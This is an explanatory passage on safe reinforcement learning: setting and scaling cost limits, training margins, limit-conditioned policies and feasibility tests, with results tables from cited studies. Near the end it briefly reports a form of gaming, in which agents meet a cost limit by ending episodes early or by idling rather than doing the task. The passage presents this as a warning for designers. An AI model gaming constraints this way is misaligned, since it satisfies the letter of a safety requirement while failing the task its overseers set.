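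A clearly stated frequency can still be infeasible. For example, "never touch the ground" means a frequency of 0%, which no policy could meet.

### Looser limits for harder tasks

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng scale the limit to the difficulty of the task. They rank the three navigation tasks from Goal, the easiest, through Push to Button, which has moving obstacles, and give them limits of 20, 35 and 40. Three running robots with speed limits get a limit of 5. For comparison, they also trained every method at a uniform limit of 20. These are the results for PPO-Lagrangian:

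| Task | Scaled limit | Return (cost) at scaled limit | Return (cost) at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 (4.8) | 2,803 (20.8) |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 (4.9) | 3,075 (19.5) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 (5.0) | 6,248 (19.7) |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 (20.7) | 23.50 (20.7) |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 (36.2) | 1.81 (19.8) |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 (38.3) | 2.62 (18.5) |

All four methods had returns below 3 in Push and Button at the uniform limit. The looser limits multiplied PPO-Lagrangian's return by 2.6 in Push and 3.4 in Button, which leaves room for larger differences between algorithms.

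Li, Ruan and Geng justify scaling by arguing that one limit for all tasks can be infeasible in hard tasks and meaningless in easy ones. Their results support a weaker claim, that the uniform limit left very little return to compare in two of the six tasks. The limit of 20 was feasible in Push and Button, because PPO-Lagrangian met it in both. It also restricted the running robots, whose costs rose from about 5 to about 20 when the limit allowed it.

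They give no formula for converting task difficulty into a cost limit, so two research groups could rank the tasks identically and still choose different limits. The limits recommended from the Leiden experiments serve the same purpose but have a clearer basis, because they are based on the slope of a measured return-cost curve.

Scaling the limit to the task is a poor way to set a safety requirement, because it allows the robot in Button twice as many unsafe steps as the one in Goal just because Button is the harder task. If the obstacles were people, a harder task would not justify hitting them more often. If meeting the requirement leaves almost no return, the designer should redesign the robot or the task, or accept the low return, rather than raise the limit.

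### Training to a stricter limit than required

Whatever its origin, a limit on average cost leaves some trained agents above it. Spoor and colleagues didn't test whether a stricter training limit solves this, but their results allow a rough calculation of the margin. If costs vary between runs with a standard deviation s and follow a normal distribution, about 95% of runs stay below d when the average is at most d − 1.645s. For a required limit of 25:

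| Task and update rule | Average cost | Standard deviation | Estimated share of runs over 25 | Average needed for 95% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, plain gradient | 25.5 | 0.6 | 82% | 24.1 |
| Hopper, plain gradient | 24.5 | 6.2 | 47% | 14.8 |
| Circle, PID | 23.4 | 6.6 | 40% | 14.1 |
| Button, PID | 24.9 | 8.4 | 49% | 11.2 |

In Goal, most runs are slightly over the limit, so training to a limit of about 23.5 should be enough. In Button, the average would have to fall by more than half. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which can also change with the limit. In Circle, for example, the standard deviation under the plain gradient update was 7.7 at a limit of 25 and 2.4 at a limit of 10, so a margin calculated at 25 would be wider than necessary.

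How much return is lost by training to a stricter limit depends on the curve of return against cost limit. In Circle, the plain gradient agents had about the same return at both limits (42.4 at 10 and 41.8 at 25). In Goal, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 removed most of the return. A stricter training limit can also fail to lower the cost enough. With the PID update in Button, agents trained to a limit of 10 averaged a cost of 15.6, above the 11.2 needed, and their return was 29% lower than at a limit of 25.

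A less demanding option is to train several agents and deploy one that meets the limit. Its low cost may be partly due to luck, so it has to be tested on new episodes. For each robot, Zhang and colleagues picked the FOCOPS agent with the highest return among those that met the limit at the end of training, and ran it for ten more episodes from new random seeds. Three of the six agents exceeded their limits: Ant by 2%, HalfCheetah by 4% and Humanoid by 7%. Only Humanoid's excess was larger than the statistical uncertainty, but a margin of a few per cent below the limit would have been sensible in all three cases.

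Margins work less well when the agent learns its cost from human judgements. Li, Ruan and Geng tested an agent in Goal whose learned cost model underestimated the real cost, so its real cost ended at 27.0 instead of 20. Training it to lower limits of 18, 15 and 10 reduced its real cost, but they found the trade-off between return and cost worse than with a better cost model. They also point out that with learned constraints, the true limit is often implicit in people's labels, so the designer has no number to lower.

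### One policy for many limits

All these procedures fix the limit before training. A designer who later wants a different limit has to retrain a Lagrangian agent, because its multiplier and policy have adapted to the old one. Two lines of research instead give the limit to the policy as an input.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an offline method, trained only on recorded episodes, that lets the designer set new reward and cost targets after training. At each step, a transformer receives the recent states and actions, the reward it should still collect and the cost it may still incur, and it predicts the next action. During training, both targets come from what actually happened in the recorded episode.

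They give a second reason to avoid a multiplier in offline learning. Recorded episodes come from other policies, so estimates of a new policy's cost are often biased. Overestimating every policy's return by 2 doesn't change how the policies rank, but if every policy's cost is underestimated by 2, a policy with a true cost of 27 appears to meet a limit of 25.

Adding a cost target to the input wasn't enough to make the agent safe, so Liu and colleagues also changed the training method. One difficulty is that the return and cost targets can conflict. In the three-behaviour example, no policy has a return of 10 at a cost of 10. When Liu and colleagues varied the cost target after training, the agent's actual cost followed it well between recorded levels and then levelled off. An agent that only imitated the recorded behaviour failed outside the range of the data.

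*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a Lagrangian-style cost penalty to the training of a transformer that still takes the cost limit as an input. It also gives more weight to recorded episodes with a good trade-off between reward and cost.

For agents that learn by trial and error, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect experience at a few limits and then train one policy for a whole range. They write the predicted future reward or cost of an action as a product

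Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

where ψ describes the state and action, and z depends only on the limit. The algorithm can then estimate Q at a limit it has never tried, solve a small optimisation problem for the multiplier at that limit, and train the policy to match the result.

They prove that, if z(d) is close to a polynomial, the error in Q shrinks as the number of training limits grows, for any limit between the lowest and highest of them. At limits the agent had not trained on, their method was safer and earned more reward than the alternatives they tested. The gap was largest in tasks with many state and action variables, where none of the alternatives adapted safely. The main drawback they name is the amount of computation the method needs.

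Both approaches could perform poorly where the return-cost curve has a sharp corner. Suppose that, in the three-behaviour example, an agent is trained only at limits of 5 and 50, learns the best behaviour at each, and interpolates between them. At a limit of 25, it would drive fast in 44% of episodes and stand still in the rest. That meets the limit but returns only 4.4 instead of 7.5, because the agent never learned to drive carefully. Adding a training limit of 10 would fix this.

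A policy that takes the cost limit as an input can save a lot of work when choosing a limit. The Leiden group needed 250 training runs to measure one curve, but a designer can test 20 limits on one trained policy and measure the return and actual cost at each. These measurements show what this policy achieves, which may be well below the best possible. The policy also accepts any number as a limit, including an infeasible one, so the designer has to check the measured cost against the limit entered.

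### Testing feasibility before training

A designer can often check whether a limit is feasible before training on the full task. They can train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to minimise cost alone, then measure the resulting policy's average cost on new episodes. If that average is clearly below the limit, the limit is feasible, because this policy meets it.

How many episodes this takes depends on the slack. Suppose the robot in the three-behaviour example learns to stand still, at an average cost of 5, and costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 10. To show with 95% confidence that the average is below the limit, the designer needs about 30 episodes if the limit is 8 and about 27,000 if it is 5.1.

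An agent can meet a cost limit by ending its episodes early instead of learning to act safely. Roy and colleagues warn that penalties can teach an agent to end episodes as early as possible. For example, a Hopper that falls over at once ends the episode without exceeding its speed limit. The designer therefore has to check what the policy does, and may need to keep episodes at a fixed length or penalize early endings.

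Passing also doesn't mean that the agent can do anything useful within the limit, as the idle video-game character showed. Finding out whether the agent can do the task within the limit requires training with the reward or a success constraint.

If the cost stays above the limit, the test is inconclusive, because the lowest cost found in training is only an upper bound on the lowest achievable cost. The agent may have needed more training or a larger network, or it may have settled into a behaviour where any small change raises the cost. A robot that has to cross a hazard to reach a safe area can get stuck this way, because its first steps towards safety raise the cost.

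A search over penalty weights can easily miss a good policy. In Roy and colleagues' video-game experiments, only two pairs of weights worked for the marker and lava rules: 0.1 for the marker with 2 for lava, and 0.25 for the marker with 1 for lava. A coarser search could have missed both. Their search with three rules found no good policy, although a later agent obeyed all three and reached its goal.

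A single recorded episode with a very low cost doesn't show that a policy can achieve that cost on average, because the robot may have started in an unusually safe place. Liu and colleagues mention such lucky episodes as a limitation of judging a task by the best results in a dataset.

Proving that a limit is infeasible means showing that every policy exceeds it. In a small problem with known transition probabilities, linear programming can calculate the lowest achievable cost exactly. For larger problems, a physical argument sometimes works. If a robot starts every episode inside a hazard and needs at least six steps to drive out, no policy can bring its cost below 6.
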